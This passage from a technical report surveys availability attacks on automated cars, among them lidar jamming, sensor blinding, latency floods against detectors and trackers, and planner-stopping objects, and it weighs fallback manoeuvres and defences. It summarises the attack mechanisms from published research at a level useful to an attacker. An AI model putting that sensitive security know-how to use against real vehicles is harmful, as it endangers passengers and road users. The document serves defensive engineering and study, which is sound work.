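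Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The system failed to detect an object the size of an SUV, and the vehicle crashed into a mock car. According to their project page, they ran this test on a closed private road at night, at 5 km/h to avoid damage. They demonstrated the loss of lidar data at 60 km/h and the resulting crash at walking pace, but not a crash at high speed or in a production robotaxi.

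Some newer lidars mark their pulses with a "fingerprint", probably a particular interval between two pulses, and reject reflections that lack it. If an attacker sends pulses fast enough, some match the interval by chance. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses and so more laser power, which could exceed the eye-safety limit.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that recovers the hidden objects. Lidars normally keep only the strongest peak of each returning signal, so they discard any weaker reflection from a real object. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers and produces the same pattern in each, while real reflections differ because each laser hits something different. The researchers trained a neural network to separate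 the two by this difference.

They tested the defence by jamming a lidar they had developed with a major supplier. In four static scenes, jamming cut the best object detector's score from 67.1 out of 100 to zero, and the defence restored it to 69.4. The defence recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h.

The defence also takes up computing time. On a top-of-the-range desktop graphics card, it processed one scan every 32 milliseconds, about a third of a 100-millisecond budget. Running it only when a simpler program detects jamming would save that time in normal driving. The defence also needs a lidar that outputs the full signal, so a software update alone would not protect most existing sensors.

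Attackers can also interfere with lidar without electronics. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes how roadside mirrors redirect the lidar's beams towards a real object, making the object appear to be somewhere else. In earlier tests, these false objects made a real vehicle brake unnecessarily. *MirrorGuard* proposes software that removes the false points from the lidar data.

### Blinding cameras, radar and satellite navigation

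A bright light saturates part of a camera's sensor, so the affected pixels record only white. If the camera then shortens its exposure, the rest of the image darkens. A low sun has the same effect, so carmakers already use cameras that handle strong contrast and have overlapping views. An attacker's light is harder to design for because the attacker can keep it aimed at the camera and because a strong laser can permanently damage pixels.

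Radar is vulnerable to interference because its signal has to travel to the target and back. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while a signal sent directly at the radar weakens only with the square. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker and the interfering signal only 4 times weaker. A weak transmitter beside the road can therefore mask the echo from a distant car. Radars in other cars cause milder interference by accident, and manufacturers reduce it by varying the frequency and timing of their signals.

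Satellite-navigation signals reach the ground with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Over open ground, a 10-milliwatt transmitter a kilometre away would produce a signal some 20,000 times stronger. A car that loses satellite reception can continue for a while by measuring its wheel rotations and turns, but the errors add up. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If its estimate of its direction is wrong by half a degree, it reaches the edge of the lane after

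0.8 / tan(0.5°) ≈ 92 metres

At 20 m/s that takes 4.6 seconds. In practice, a car can correct the error by using cameras to detect lane markings, and many automated cars find their position mainly by matching lidar data to a map. Jamming satellite navigation alone is therefore unlikely to stop a well-equipped robotaxi at once. Map matching can also be attacked. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) identifies places where false lidar points would disturb it most, and reports making a real robot misjudge its position on a long journey. A wrong position can be more dangerous than none because the robot keeps driving.

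### What sensor fusion can recover

Combining several kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, is the main protection against losing one of them. Suppose the lidar misses an obstacle once in 100 times and the camera twice in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss it with a probability of

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or once in 5,000 times. If an attacker blinds the lidar, the camera alone misses the obstacle once in 50 times. The car can still drive, but it is 100 times as likely to miss something.

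Whether sensor fusion helps depends on how the software handles disagreement between sensors. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who hides objects from the lidar must also blind the camera, but anyone who can create a phantom in one sensor can stop the car. If it brakes only when two sensors agree, phantoms do less harm, but blinding one of the two is enough to hide a real obstacle. A third kind of sensor allows a majority vote, which still works with one sensor blinded, provided the other two both detect the obstacle.

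If the software can identify which sensor has failed, it can ignore that sensor and slow down. A total white-out is easy to recognise. An attack that removes only one car from the lidar data is much harder to recognise, because the lane looks empty.

### Overloading perception

The computer can also fail to process sensor data in time, even when the sensors work perfectly. Many object detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects, because several overlapping boxes may fit the same car. A step called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes and keeps the best one for each object. In the worst case it compares every pair, so n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000.

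Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, trace how researchers learned to exploit this. *Phantom Sponges* (2023) altered camera images so that the detector proposed many non-existent objects but still found the real ones, so a monitor that checked only accuracy might not have detected the attack. *SlowLiDAR* (2023) slowed six lidar detection programs. *Overload* (2023) measured the delay on a small computer of the kind used in robots. One detector's time per image rose 13-fold, from about 16 milliseconds to more than 200, and another's rose 11-fold, from about 12 milliseconds to more than 120. These attacks changed the data digitally, without placing anything in front of a camera or lidar.

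Processing time grows more slowly than the number of pairs of boxes, because graphics processors make many comparisons at once. A more recent attack, *Groundswell*, increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the number of pairs about 35,000-fold, but processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

An independent study, *EVADE*, retested four published attacks on 15 detection models. An attack built for one version or size of a model did not work on another, and patterns designed to work on any image failed on images from a different dataset. An attacker therefore has to know the exact software in the target car. Chen and colleagues suggest buying or renting the same model of car and taking its software apart, which is laborious but would give access to every car with that version. From measurements on seven hardware platforms, *EVADE* also calculates that the attacks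 could not extend the suppression step beyond 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor, though an older detector on an ordinary processor could take 2 seconds.

### Overloading the tracker

After detection, a program called a tracker matches each object to those in earlier images. It also keeps unmatched objects in memory for a while, in case a pedestrian who has walked behind a van reappears. *SlowTrack* (2024) exploits this memory with phantoms that reappear just often enough for the tracker to keep them. If a detector passes on at most D objects per image and the tracker remembers each for R images, the list can grow to about

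m = R × D

With a limit of 500 objects per image and a memory of 30 images, the tracker can accumulate 15,000 entries, which it has to compare with up to 500 objects in each new image. Limiting the number of objects per image therefore does not solve the problem. In a simulator running the driving system Apollo, *SlowTrack* caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

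*TrackShield* is a defence against this attack. It monitors how fast the list grows, limits new entries when the growth looks abnormal and deletes entries with few matches. It also caps the number of comparisons at all times, even when it has not detected an attack. Gu and colleagues tested it on a computer designed for robots and vehicles. The attack increased the average list length from about 20 entries to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. With *TrackShield*, tracking took 6.27 milliseconds. Total processing time for the slowest 1% of images was at least 190.9 milliseconds without the defence and at least 48.8 with it. The lower figure is within a budget of 100 milliseconds but not one of 33.

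*TrackShield* restores the tracker's speed but does not aim to restore its accuracy, which the attack had cut from a score of 57.19 to 1.08. A car could therefore receive prompt reports about objects that do not exist. The attack harms integrity as well as availability, and meeting the deadline restores only availability.

Some newer detectors avoid non-maximum suppression by producing a fixed number of results. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found that this protects the detector but not the tracker that uses its results. They altered recorded driving images and timed three such detectors. When the changes were too faint for a person to see, total processing time with a commonly used tracker rose by 9% to 47%, and every image met a 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as strong, one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed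 every deadline.

They also tested a limit on the number of objects passed to the tracker. For one detector, a limit of ten cut the slowdown from 8% to 1% but discarded 58% of the detections in normal images, which would do more harm than the attack. A limit of 40 kept 97% of the detections but left almost all of the slowdown. Such a limit is useful mainly as a last resort against a much larger flood of objects, and only if the software keeps those nearest the car's path.

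Another defence is to train the detector to ignore phantoms. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that *Overload* slowed ordinary detectors by factors of 1.1 to 13.5 and that detectors trained this way withstood it.

Two research groups have carried out such attacks physically by projecting patterns of light into the scene. *SlowPerception* reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of its simulated drives, and *DetStorm* reports delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Gu and colleagues note that none of the perception attacks compared in their survey was fully tested on the road. A projected pattern would also be hard to see in daylight and would have to stay in view as the car approached. For production cars, lidar jamming is the better-demonstrated threat.

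### Making the planner too cautious

An attacker can also stop a car whose sensors and computers are working properly, because planning software is deliberately cautious. Suppose a car has 0.75 metres between each side and the edge of its lane, and its planner requires 1 metre of clearance from any object. An empty box 20 centimetres outside the lane would leave only 0.95 metres of clearance. Unless the planner has a rule for relaxing the requirement or moving over, the car will wait behind the box indefinitely.

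*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) introduced PlanFuzz, a program that searches for such failures systematically. It automatically varies traffic scenes to find harmless changes that make a planner stop or abandon its task. The attacker could only add ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from open-source driving systems. The researchers examined the consequences in simulation and with data recorded on real vehicles, but did not stop a robotaxi on the road. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review of the field, such flaws can also cause sudden braking or abandoned lane changes.

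In July 2023, activists opposed to the expansion of robotaxi services stopped Waymo and Cruise cars on public roads in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The activists did not need to know how the software worked. This is the only attack in this section known to have been used on driverless cars in commercial service.

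Making the planner less cautious would reduce these stops, but a planner that ignores a box might also ignore a child crouching beside it. It is safer to correct specific errors, for example by letting the car pass a stationary object slowly with less clearance. PlanFuzz can help developers find such errors before an attacker does. These corrections would not have helped against the cones, because there is good reason for a car not to drive with an unknown object on its bonnet.

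### Delaying messages between cars

Some automated cars may also use radio messages from other vehicles. A car that receives the speed and acceleration of the one ahead can follow it more closely and smoothly than it could using only its own sensors. An attacker who floods the equipment that relays these messages can delay them without blocking them completely.

*Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this with a real electric car on a 230-metre lane. The car followed a simulated vehicle and received that vehicle's data through a real roadside radio unit. The researchers first flooded the unit with false network traffic and measured round-trip delays of 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. In the driving trials, they added delays of this size artificially so that they could repeat each test exactly.

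They compared three versions of the car's speed control. The first received only the current position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead. The second also received that vehicle's planned movements for the next 16 seconds. The third used the timestamp to work out how late the plan was and skipped to the part that applied at that moment. If the plan ran out, it assumed the vehicle ahead would stop.

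The researchers ran 13 attack scenarios with two vehicles and again with three. The first version crashed in seven trials in each set-up, mostly at delays above about one second, and its speed error rose by up to 93%. The versions that shared intentions had no collisions, and their speed error rose by at most 4.8%. Sharing intentions added only 43.5 kilobits of data a second, and the vehicle ahead had already calculated its plan for its own use. The third version kept its distance but drove more harshly, with up to 109% more acceleration and braking effort than without an attack.

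These collisions were with a simulated vehicle, which the real car's lidar could not detect. A production car would normally measure the gap to a real vehicle itself and could brake even if every message were late. The remedy works only while the vehicle ahead follows its plan. If that vehicle brakes for a child, a plan it sent two seconds earlier is wrong, and the following car may still act on it. Gupta and colleagues did not test emergency braking.

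In *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, Li, Liu and Yang (2025) simulated six kinds of attack, including one that discards messages, on cars using adaptive cruise control on a ring road. Electric cars kept steadier speeds and recovered faster than petrol cars. Li and colleagues caution that their mathematical scenarios may not correspond to real attacks.

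Cars can also share what their sensors detect, so that one can warn another about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single hijacked car could abuse this by sending data that make the receiving car's detector propose hundreds of false objects, or more than a thousand in some programs. On a test vehicle's computer, the attack raised the delay per image from about 0.05 seconds to between 1 and 4 seconds, depending on the program. The researchers used recorded data from a simulator, and the vehicle did not drive.

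The effect depended heavily on the hardware. With the test vehicle's graphics card, the attack made three of the four programs take more than 1.5 seconds on at least 96% of images. With a much faster card, it did so for only one program, although the others still took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds on average.

One existing defence checks for false data by repeating the detection with different groups of cars. Because this repeats an already slow calculation, it increased the slowdown of one program from 81 times to 778 times. Training the programs to resist the attack severely reduced the accuracy of most of them. A simpler precaution would be to stop the shared calculation at a deadline and continue with the car's own sensors. The car would then lose its view around the lorry but keep its view of the road ahead.

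### Driving from a distant computer

Some researchers propose moving perception and planning to remote servers, which are more powerful than a computer in the car. The car then has to send each image to the server and receive each command soon enough for it to be useful.

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tested the effects of network delay and packet loss on a Duckiebot, a small teaching robot, on an indoor-scale track with three stop signs. A server processed the camera images and controlled the wheels. With an added delay of 100 milliseconds, the robot stopped at all three signs, but at 150 milliseconds it missed them all. At 250 milliseconds it left its lane and did not complete the lap. When 2% of the data packets were lost, it stopped only at the first sign.

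The exact limits apply only to this robot, because they depend on speed, braking and the control software. A full-size car at 20 m/s travels 3 metres in 150 milliseconds. A busy mobile network can cause such delays without any attack, which is a strong reason to keep steering and braking on board and to use the remote link only for tasks that can wait.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel did not test a defence. One option is to timestamp every image and have the car reject commands based on images that are too old. For the Duckiebot, a limit of 100 milliseconds of added delay would have caught the failures at 150 milliseconds. But the robot would also have stopped whenever the network was briefly slow, so an attacker could immobilise it by adding just over 100 milliseconds of delay.

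## What an automated car does when it loses a function

When an automated car loses a camera, a control unit or its computing time, either a person has to take over or the car has to stop itself. An attack on availability triggers this fallback, but whether anyone gets hurt depends largely on what the car does next and on the road it is on.

### Who takes over at each level

At Level 2, the driver is always the fallback, and United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems leave responsibility with the driver. If an attacker blinds the camera, the assistance can simply switch off, as long as the driver is actually watching and the steering and brakes still work.

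At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the automated system has to keep driving until the driver is ready to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", which tells the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, or if the failure is severe, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation counts loss of the power supply as a severe failure, and a car can carry out a controlled manoeuvre after that loss only if it has a second supply.

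At Level 4, the system cannot count on a driver, because the passengers may be asleep or the car may be empty. It has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Remote staff can assist unless the attack has cut the radio link.

The automation therefore has to keep working for longer after an attack begins at each higher level. A Level 2 car can lose it at once if the driver is alert. A Level 3 car needs it until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped, and a Level 4 car always needs it until the car has stopped somewhere acceptable.

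### The manoeuvres and what each one needs

The standard ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets requirements for two kinds of lane stop. In a straight stop, the car brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the markings. In August 2024, ISO registered a project for a second part of the standard, on shoulder stops.

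In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) also consider letting a damaged car "limp" to an exit or parking area. Under ISO's definitions, this would arguably still be driving rather than a minimal risk manoeuvre, which begins only when the system can no longer continue the driving task.

| Response | What the car does | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without following the lane | Brakes, stability control, some detection of what is ahead |
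| In-lane stop | Brakes and follows the lane | The same, plus steering and knowledge of the lane's position |
| Shoulder stop | Changes lane and stops beside the traffic | The same, plus a view to the side and rear, and a free shoulder |
| Driving on to a safer place | Continues slowly to an exit or parking area | Nearly everything, including the motor, at reduced performance |

A straight stop is adequate only on a straight road. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h through a bend with a radius of 700 metres and needs 117 metres to stop. If its wheels point straight ahead, it moves sideways out of its lane by about

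117² / (2 × 700) ≈ 10 metres

With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking after 33 metres, while it is still going fast.

A shoulder stop requires the car to know what is coming up behind. The United Nations regulation permits Level 3 lane keeping above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the sensors detect nobody in the next lane, the system must still assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit. The system should not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². For a move into a slower lane, the regulation's values give a minimum clear view to the rear of about

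0.4 × Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3.7) + 0.5 × v

where v is the car's own speed in m/s and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going. On a road with a limit of 110 km/h, a car still travelling at 110 needs a view of 28 metres. If it has slowed to 60 km/h, it needs 84 metres. An attacker who shortens the range of the rear sensors can thus prevent the car from leaving its lane, and slowing down first makes that more likely.

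According to ISO, the car should stop "in the safest achievable way", not as quickly as possible, and it may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. If a failure disables the automated system itself, a simpler vehicle function brings the car to a stop along its path. ISO calls this a failure mitigation strategy, not a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a stop made without analysing the surroundings can end safely by chance, but so can any other manoeuvre.

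Even a proper minimal risk manoeuvre may leave the car in a dangerous position, because "minimal" means only the lowest risk the car could still achieve. A proposed amendment to a draft global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim.

### Stopping from 110 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) when it loses a sensor. It gives the driver 10 seconds to take over, gets no response and then brakes at 4 m/s². During the takeover period it covers

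30.6 × 10 ≈ 306 metres

Braking takes 30.6 / 4 ≈ 7.6 seconds and another

30.6² / (2 × 4) ≈ 117 metres

The car therefore still has to control itself for nearly 18 seconds and more than 420 metres after the failure. If the attack has left too few sensors working for that, the car cannot give the driver the full 10 seconds and has to start braking earlier.

A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs

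1.5 × 30.6 + 30.6² / (2 × 6) ≈ 124 metres

If this driver is already following when the automated car begins to brake gently, the gap shrinks by at most about 13.5 metres, because both cars are slowing down. Someone following one or two seconds behind, which is 31 to 61 metres at this speed, has more than enough room. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 58 metres and the same driver needs a gap of 65 metres, which is more than two seconds' distance.

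The danger is greater for drivers who arrive after the car has stopped. To stop in time, they have to recognise that it is stationary from at least 124 metres away. If a bend or a lorry hides it until they are 100 metres away, they hit it at about 61 km/h, unless they can steer round it. The safety of a lane stop therefore depends on visibility and spacing, which the automated car cannot control.

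In cities, speeds are lower but drivers follow more closely. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) studies remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when the radio link fails. It uses drone recordings of a straight urban road to create about 186,000 starting positions, each with one vehicle following another. In the simulation, the front vehicle loses its link and brakes at 3.41 m/s². One model of the driver behind brakes at a constant rate after the reaction time, and the other adjusts its braking to the gap.

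| Driver's reaction time | Collisions, front vehicle braking at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions, front vehicle braking half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These are shares of the starting positions and do not predict how often cars will crash. Many positions come from successive moments of the same journey, and the simulated drivers could not swerve. Reaction times of 2 and 2.5 seconds are cautious, intended to cover nearly all drivers, so the lower rows probably overstate the risk from a typical driver. The benefit of softer braking is more robust because it appears in both models. But a vehicle that brakes softly travels further with nobody in control and may hit something in front of it.

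### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Whether a car has to stop after a failure depends on how its designers prepared it for that failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that engineers used fault-tolerance terms inconsistently, and proposed definitions based on whether the system stays safe, whether it still performs its function, and how well. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a defined, safe state. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, like an engine in limp-home mode. A fail-operational system continues with at least the performance expected of a fault-free one. A fail-unsafe system cannot stay safe.

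A steer-by-wire system with two motors illustrates the terms fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded. Each motor is fail-safe if it stops applying force when it fails, so that it does not work against the other. If the remaining motor can supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that force, say 60%, but the car can still drive safely at lower speed, the steering is fail-degraded. If the car had only one steering motor, the same failure at 110 km/h would leave it unable to steer, even though the motor had shut down as intended.

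A driverless car needs this kind of back-up, with its own command path, for every function the manoeuvre depends on. It needs a second way to apply the brakes, a second steering motor or a single motor with two independent halves, and a second computer that can at least guide the car to a stop.

Stolte and colleagues describe a Level 4 design with a separate emergency function called Safe Halt. While the main driving software is working, it continually sends Safe Halt an emergency path with a speed limit for each part. If the main software or its computer fails, the car can follow the last path Safe Halt received. That path doesn't account for a pedestrian who steps out after the failure, so Safe Halt also needs some way to detect new obstacles. Both functions control the wheels and brakes through the same motion control, which therefore needs its own redundancy.

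These labels apply to particular combinations of faults. Stolte and colleagues note that automotive engineers often assume only one fault occurs at a time. This is reasonable for a worn connector, but an attacker can disable a motor and its back-up together. A system with 20 possible faults has 190 possible pairs of faults. A steering system that is fail-operational for all 20 single faults may be fail-unsafe for some of the pairs, and an attacker needs to find only one unsafe pair.

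Two identical computers running the same software share its flaws, so a message that crashes one will probably crash the other. Kröger and Brettin recommend diversity as well as redundancy, and point to nuclear power stations, where emergency generators may differ in design so that one defect does not stop them all. In a car, the back-up computer could run simpler software written by a different team. That costs more to develop and test, but the simpler software may be easier to check because it only has to stop the car.

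### What a single low-voltage supply would undo

A car with two steering motors, two brake controllers and two computers can still lose them all at once if they share one low-voltage supply, which in many electric cars is the 12-volt system. A short circuit can pull the voltage too low for any of them to work, and the contactors then disconnect the drive battery, even if it is fully charged.

A redundant design divides the essential units between two power supplies, each with its own source of energy. If the voltage on one supply collapses, a fast switch separates the two, because otherwise a short circuit on one side would drain the other. The switch must not become another single point of failure. The supplies should also have separate control units, because an attacker who took over a shared unit could switch both supplies off.

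The size of the back-up depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose the brakes, steering, sensors and one computer together draw 1 kilowatt. To keep them running at 12 volts for a 30-second stop takes

1,000 × 30 / (3,600 × 12) ≈ 0.7 ampere-hours

Driving for 10 minutes to the next exit takes about 14 ampere-hours, plus power for the motor. A small battery is enough to stop in the lane, but a car that has to reach a safer place needs a battery 20 times as large.

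A car that has lost one of two supplies can still drive normally, but another failure could disable it. Kröger and Brettin point out that regulations don't specify how to handle such a partial failure. If the car stops immediately, an attacker can immobilise it by disabling just one supply, but continuing to the destination leaves the passengers without a back-up for the rest of the trip. It seems sensible for the car to slow down and leave the road at the next suitable place, which limits the time at risk and avoids stopping in traffic.

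### When the stop is what the attacker wants

A fallback that stops the car after any loss of function protects passengers from riding in a car with a broken system, but it also lets anyone who can cause the loss stop the car. Jamming a sensor or a radio link is enough to make the safety software stop the car, so the attacker does not need to control the brakes.

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. An attacker can't cause some of them, such as fog and landslides, but could be behind others, such as objects on the road, a lost radio connection, sensors that no longer give reliable information, or a cyberattack on a traffic management system. The car often can't tell an accident from sabotage. If its camera image turns white, it needs to be cautious whether the light comes from the sun or a laser.

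*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports experiments in which false or missing objects in the lidar data led common safety controllers to brake late, make unnecessary emergency stops or switch repeatedly between responses. The controllers worked as designed, but their designers had assumed that errors in perception would be less persistent. Simple safeguards in the control software reduced the risk considerably but did not remove it.

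A planner can also leave a car standing without triggering any fallback. *Too Afraid to Drive* reports one such case in simulation. Autoware required 1.2 metres of clearance on each side, so it stopped the car about 10 metres in front of cardboard boxes beside a clear lane. The car was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved.

A car that relies on remote help can lose that help in a place its automated system cannot handle. Brettin, Salem and colleagues give the example of a remote operator guiding an automated car through roadworks. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system may be unable to stop the car safely because it was not designed for that place. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system in the car can still perform a minimal risk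 manoeuvre without the link. An attacker could then stop the car, but not leave it in the roadworks without any control.

A car can stay stopped long after the attack ends. According to ISO, an automated system cannot return to normal by itself once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, and Kröger and Brettin add that the standard always requires a person to be involved before the car resumes its trip. This keeps a car with a serious fault from setting off again, but it also means that five seconds of jamming may put the car out of use until an operator has checked it. If an attacker stops a car once every 100 hours and each check takes half an hour, the car loses about 0.5% of its time. With an automatic restart after one minute, it would lose less than 0.02%.

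An automatic restart would suit brief losses if the car can then test the affected sensor and find it working. It would be much riskier if the attacker could resume the jamming as soon as the car pulled out into traffic. Limiting the car to one automatic restart per trip would keep most of the benefit and prevent it from repeatedly stopping and starting.

A radio transmitter can stop one car after another from the same spot, and drivers may be unable to see or reach it. Anyone can already stop a car by leaving an obstacle in the road, but drivers can see the obstacle and steer round it, or get out and remove it.

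### Stopping or driving on, by type of road

The main argument for stopping is that driving on without sensors is worse. In an earlier example, a direction error of half a degree took a car to the edge of its lane after 92 metres, or three seconds at 110 km/h. A car that has lost all its sensors therefore cannot drive to the next exit, and it may not stay in its lane while braking. Nobody has a better response to losing every sensor than slowing down as steadily as possible.

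Most attacks disable only some of a car's functions, so the car may be able to keep driving on a back-up system. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers tampered with the perception software of a scaled-down vehicle 10 seconds into a run. The vehicle switched to a back-up perception program, kept driving without an emergency halt and stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds later. The test shows that the switch can work, but the vehicle was moving at 0.33 m/s, slower than walking pace, so it doesn't show that a car could do the same in fast traffic.

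The choice also depends on the road. In the table, the automated car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s². The prompt driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the slow driver reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s².

| Road and speed | Automated car stops in | Prompt driver must see it from | Slow driver must see it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 110 km/h | 117 m | 124 m | 213 m |
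| Rural road, 90 km/h | 78 m | 90 m | 154 m |
| City street, 50 km/h | 24 m | 37 m | 63 m |

On a motorway, stopping in a lane is so dangerous that a car with partial vision should normally try to reach the hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin consider the shoulder the least risky place to stop, though not always an acceptable one. If the car has already stopped in a lane, a remote operator has to weigh moving it against leaving it there. During the move, the remote link may drop or the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers do not expect a stationary car to move. Both options may be unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin therefore suggest that a car should not drive automatically on roads where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving there.

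That restriction would protect well against an attacker who can choose where to stop a car, such as in a tunnel or on a bridge without a shoulder. It would also close many useful roads to automated cars. As Kröger and Brettin note, a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for ten, so the restriction would help less against an attack on a whole fleet.

For simplicity, Kröger and Brettin treat urban and rural roads together. They consider a stop there less critical than on a motorway because the speed difference between moving and stationary cars is smaller. That reasoning holds on a city street but not on a rural road at 90 km/h, where there may be no shoulder and a bend can hide a stopped car. Driving on slowly to a farm entrance or lay-by is often better there than stopping immediately, as long as the car can still detect the road.

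On a city street, a stop is much less likely to cause a severe crash, and the case for stopping early is strongest because pedestrians may be close by. The stopped car mostly just obstructs traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the minimal risk condition assumes that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. It lists cases in which traffic could not, including robotaxis in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked a ramp. Stopping a car in a slow street is therefore useful to an attacker who wants to block traffic, but of little use to one who wants to injure people.

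How long a car should wait before it reacts also depends on speed. If it waits half a second after losing data, it travels 15 metres without data on the motorway and 7 metres in the city. A longer wait would filter out more brief disturbances, but at 110 km/h each extra second adds 31 metres. The car can gain time by easing off the accelerator at the first sign of trouble and stopping completely only if the loss continues.

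### A flooding attack at traffic lights

*Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) compares stopping with driving on. It combines a model of the radio network with a traffic model of a street in South Carolina to simulate an attack on the radio messages that tell automated cars whether a traffic light is red and when it will change. A single transmitter at a junction sent 1,000 junk messages a second for 100 seconds, while each car's receiver could process only 600 a second.

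A car that received no valid signal message for half a second switched to its fallback one second later. Under the first policy, it made a controlled stop, braking at 3 m/s² and waiting before the stop line until messages returned. Under the second, it dropped cooperative control and drove on with ordinary adaptive cruise control, which kept a distance from the car ahead but could not recognise the red light.

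The researchers varied the share of automated cars from 10% to 90% and gave the human drivers one of four temperaments, from cautious to aggressive. Aggressive drivers, for example, kept shorter gaps and were more likely to continue after the light had changed. The researchers planned 960 runs, with ten random variations of each set-up, and completed 954. They compared each run that included an attack with an otherwise identical run without one.

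| Effect of the attack | Controlled stop | Driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars running red lights | +12%, not significant | +68% |
| Near misses between crossing vehicles | −22% | −3%, not significant |
| Share of critical rear-end situations | −2.7 percentage points | −3.1 percentage points |
| Hard braking | +18%, borderline | +16%, not significant |

The controlled stop was better at preventing the attack's most direct danger, a car driving through a red light. Some cars still ran the light because they were already too close to the line to stop comfortably.

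The effect on human drivers was smaller and depended on the policy. When automated cars drove on, the attack caused almost no additional hard braking among cautious drivers but about 8 more episodes per 1,000 vehicle-seconds (one vehicle-second is one vehicle spending one second near the junction) among aggressive drivers, who had left themselves less room. The link between temperament and additional braking had a p-value of 0.03. With four measures tested, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time, so the link needs confirmation.

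Drivers' temperament mattered far more when there was no attack. The share of critical rear-end situations was 18 times as high among the most aggressive drivers as among the most cautious, and hard braking was 13 times as high. Bello and colleagues conclude that developers should not test a fallback only among cautious drivers, because such a test would miss the additional braking.

Bello and colleagues attribute the fall in rear-end risk to shorter queues, since cars that cannot detect a red light stop less often. The fall does not mean that the attack made the junction safer. Shorter queues better explain the result for cars that drove on than for cars that stopped and waited.

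The automated cars' own radio traffic caused much of the message loss. Without an attacker, the proportion of signal messages that arrived fell from 61% to 26% as the cars' share rose from 10% to 90%. At 90%, the attack lowered it only to about 18%. A fallback that responds to lost messages would therefore operate often in ordinary traffic, and stopping each time could cause long delays. The study's safety metrics do not count the time cars spend waiting at a green light they cannot detect.

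The simulated cars also relied on radio alone to decide whether to stop or go, although a camera can read a traffic light. A car with both could ignore the flood in most conditions and would need neither fallback. The radio model has not been checked against measurements on a real street, and the simulation represents drivers as sets of parameters and keeps the attacker in one place. The results favour a controlled stop over entering a junction without knowing the signal, but only at city speeds and for cars with no second way to see the light, and they do not apply to stopping in a motorway lane.

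## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic

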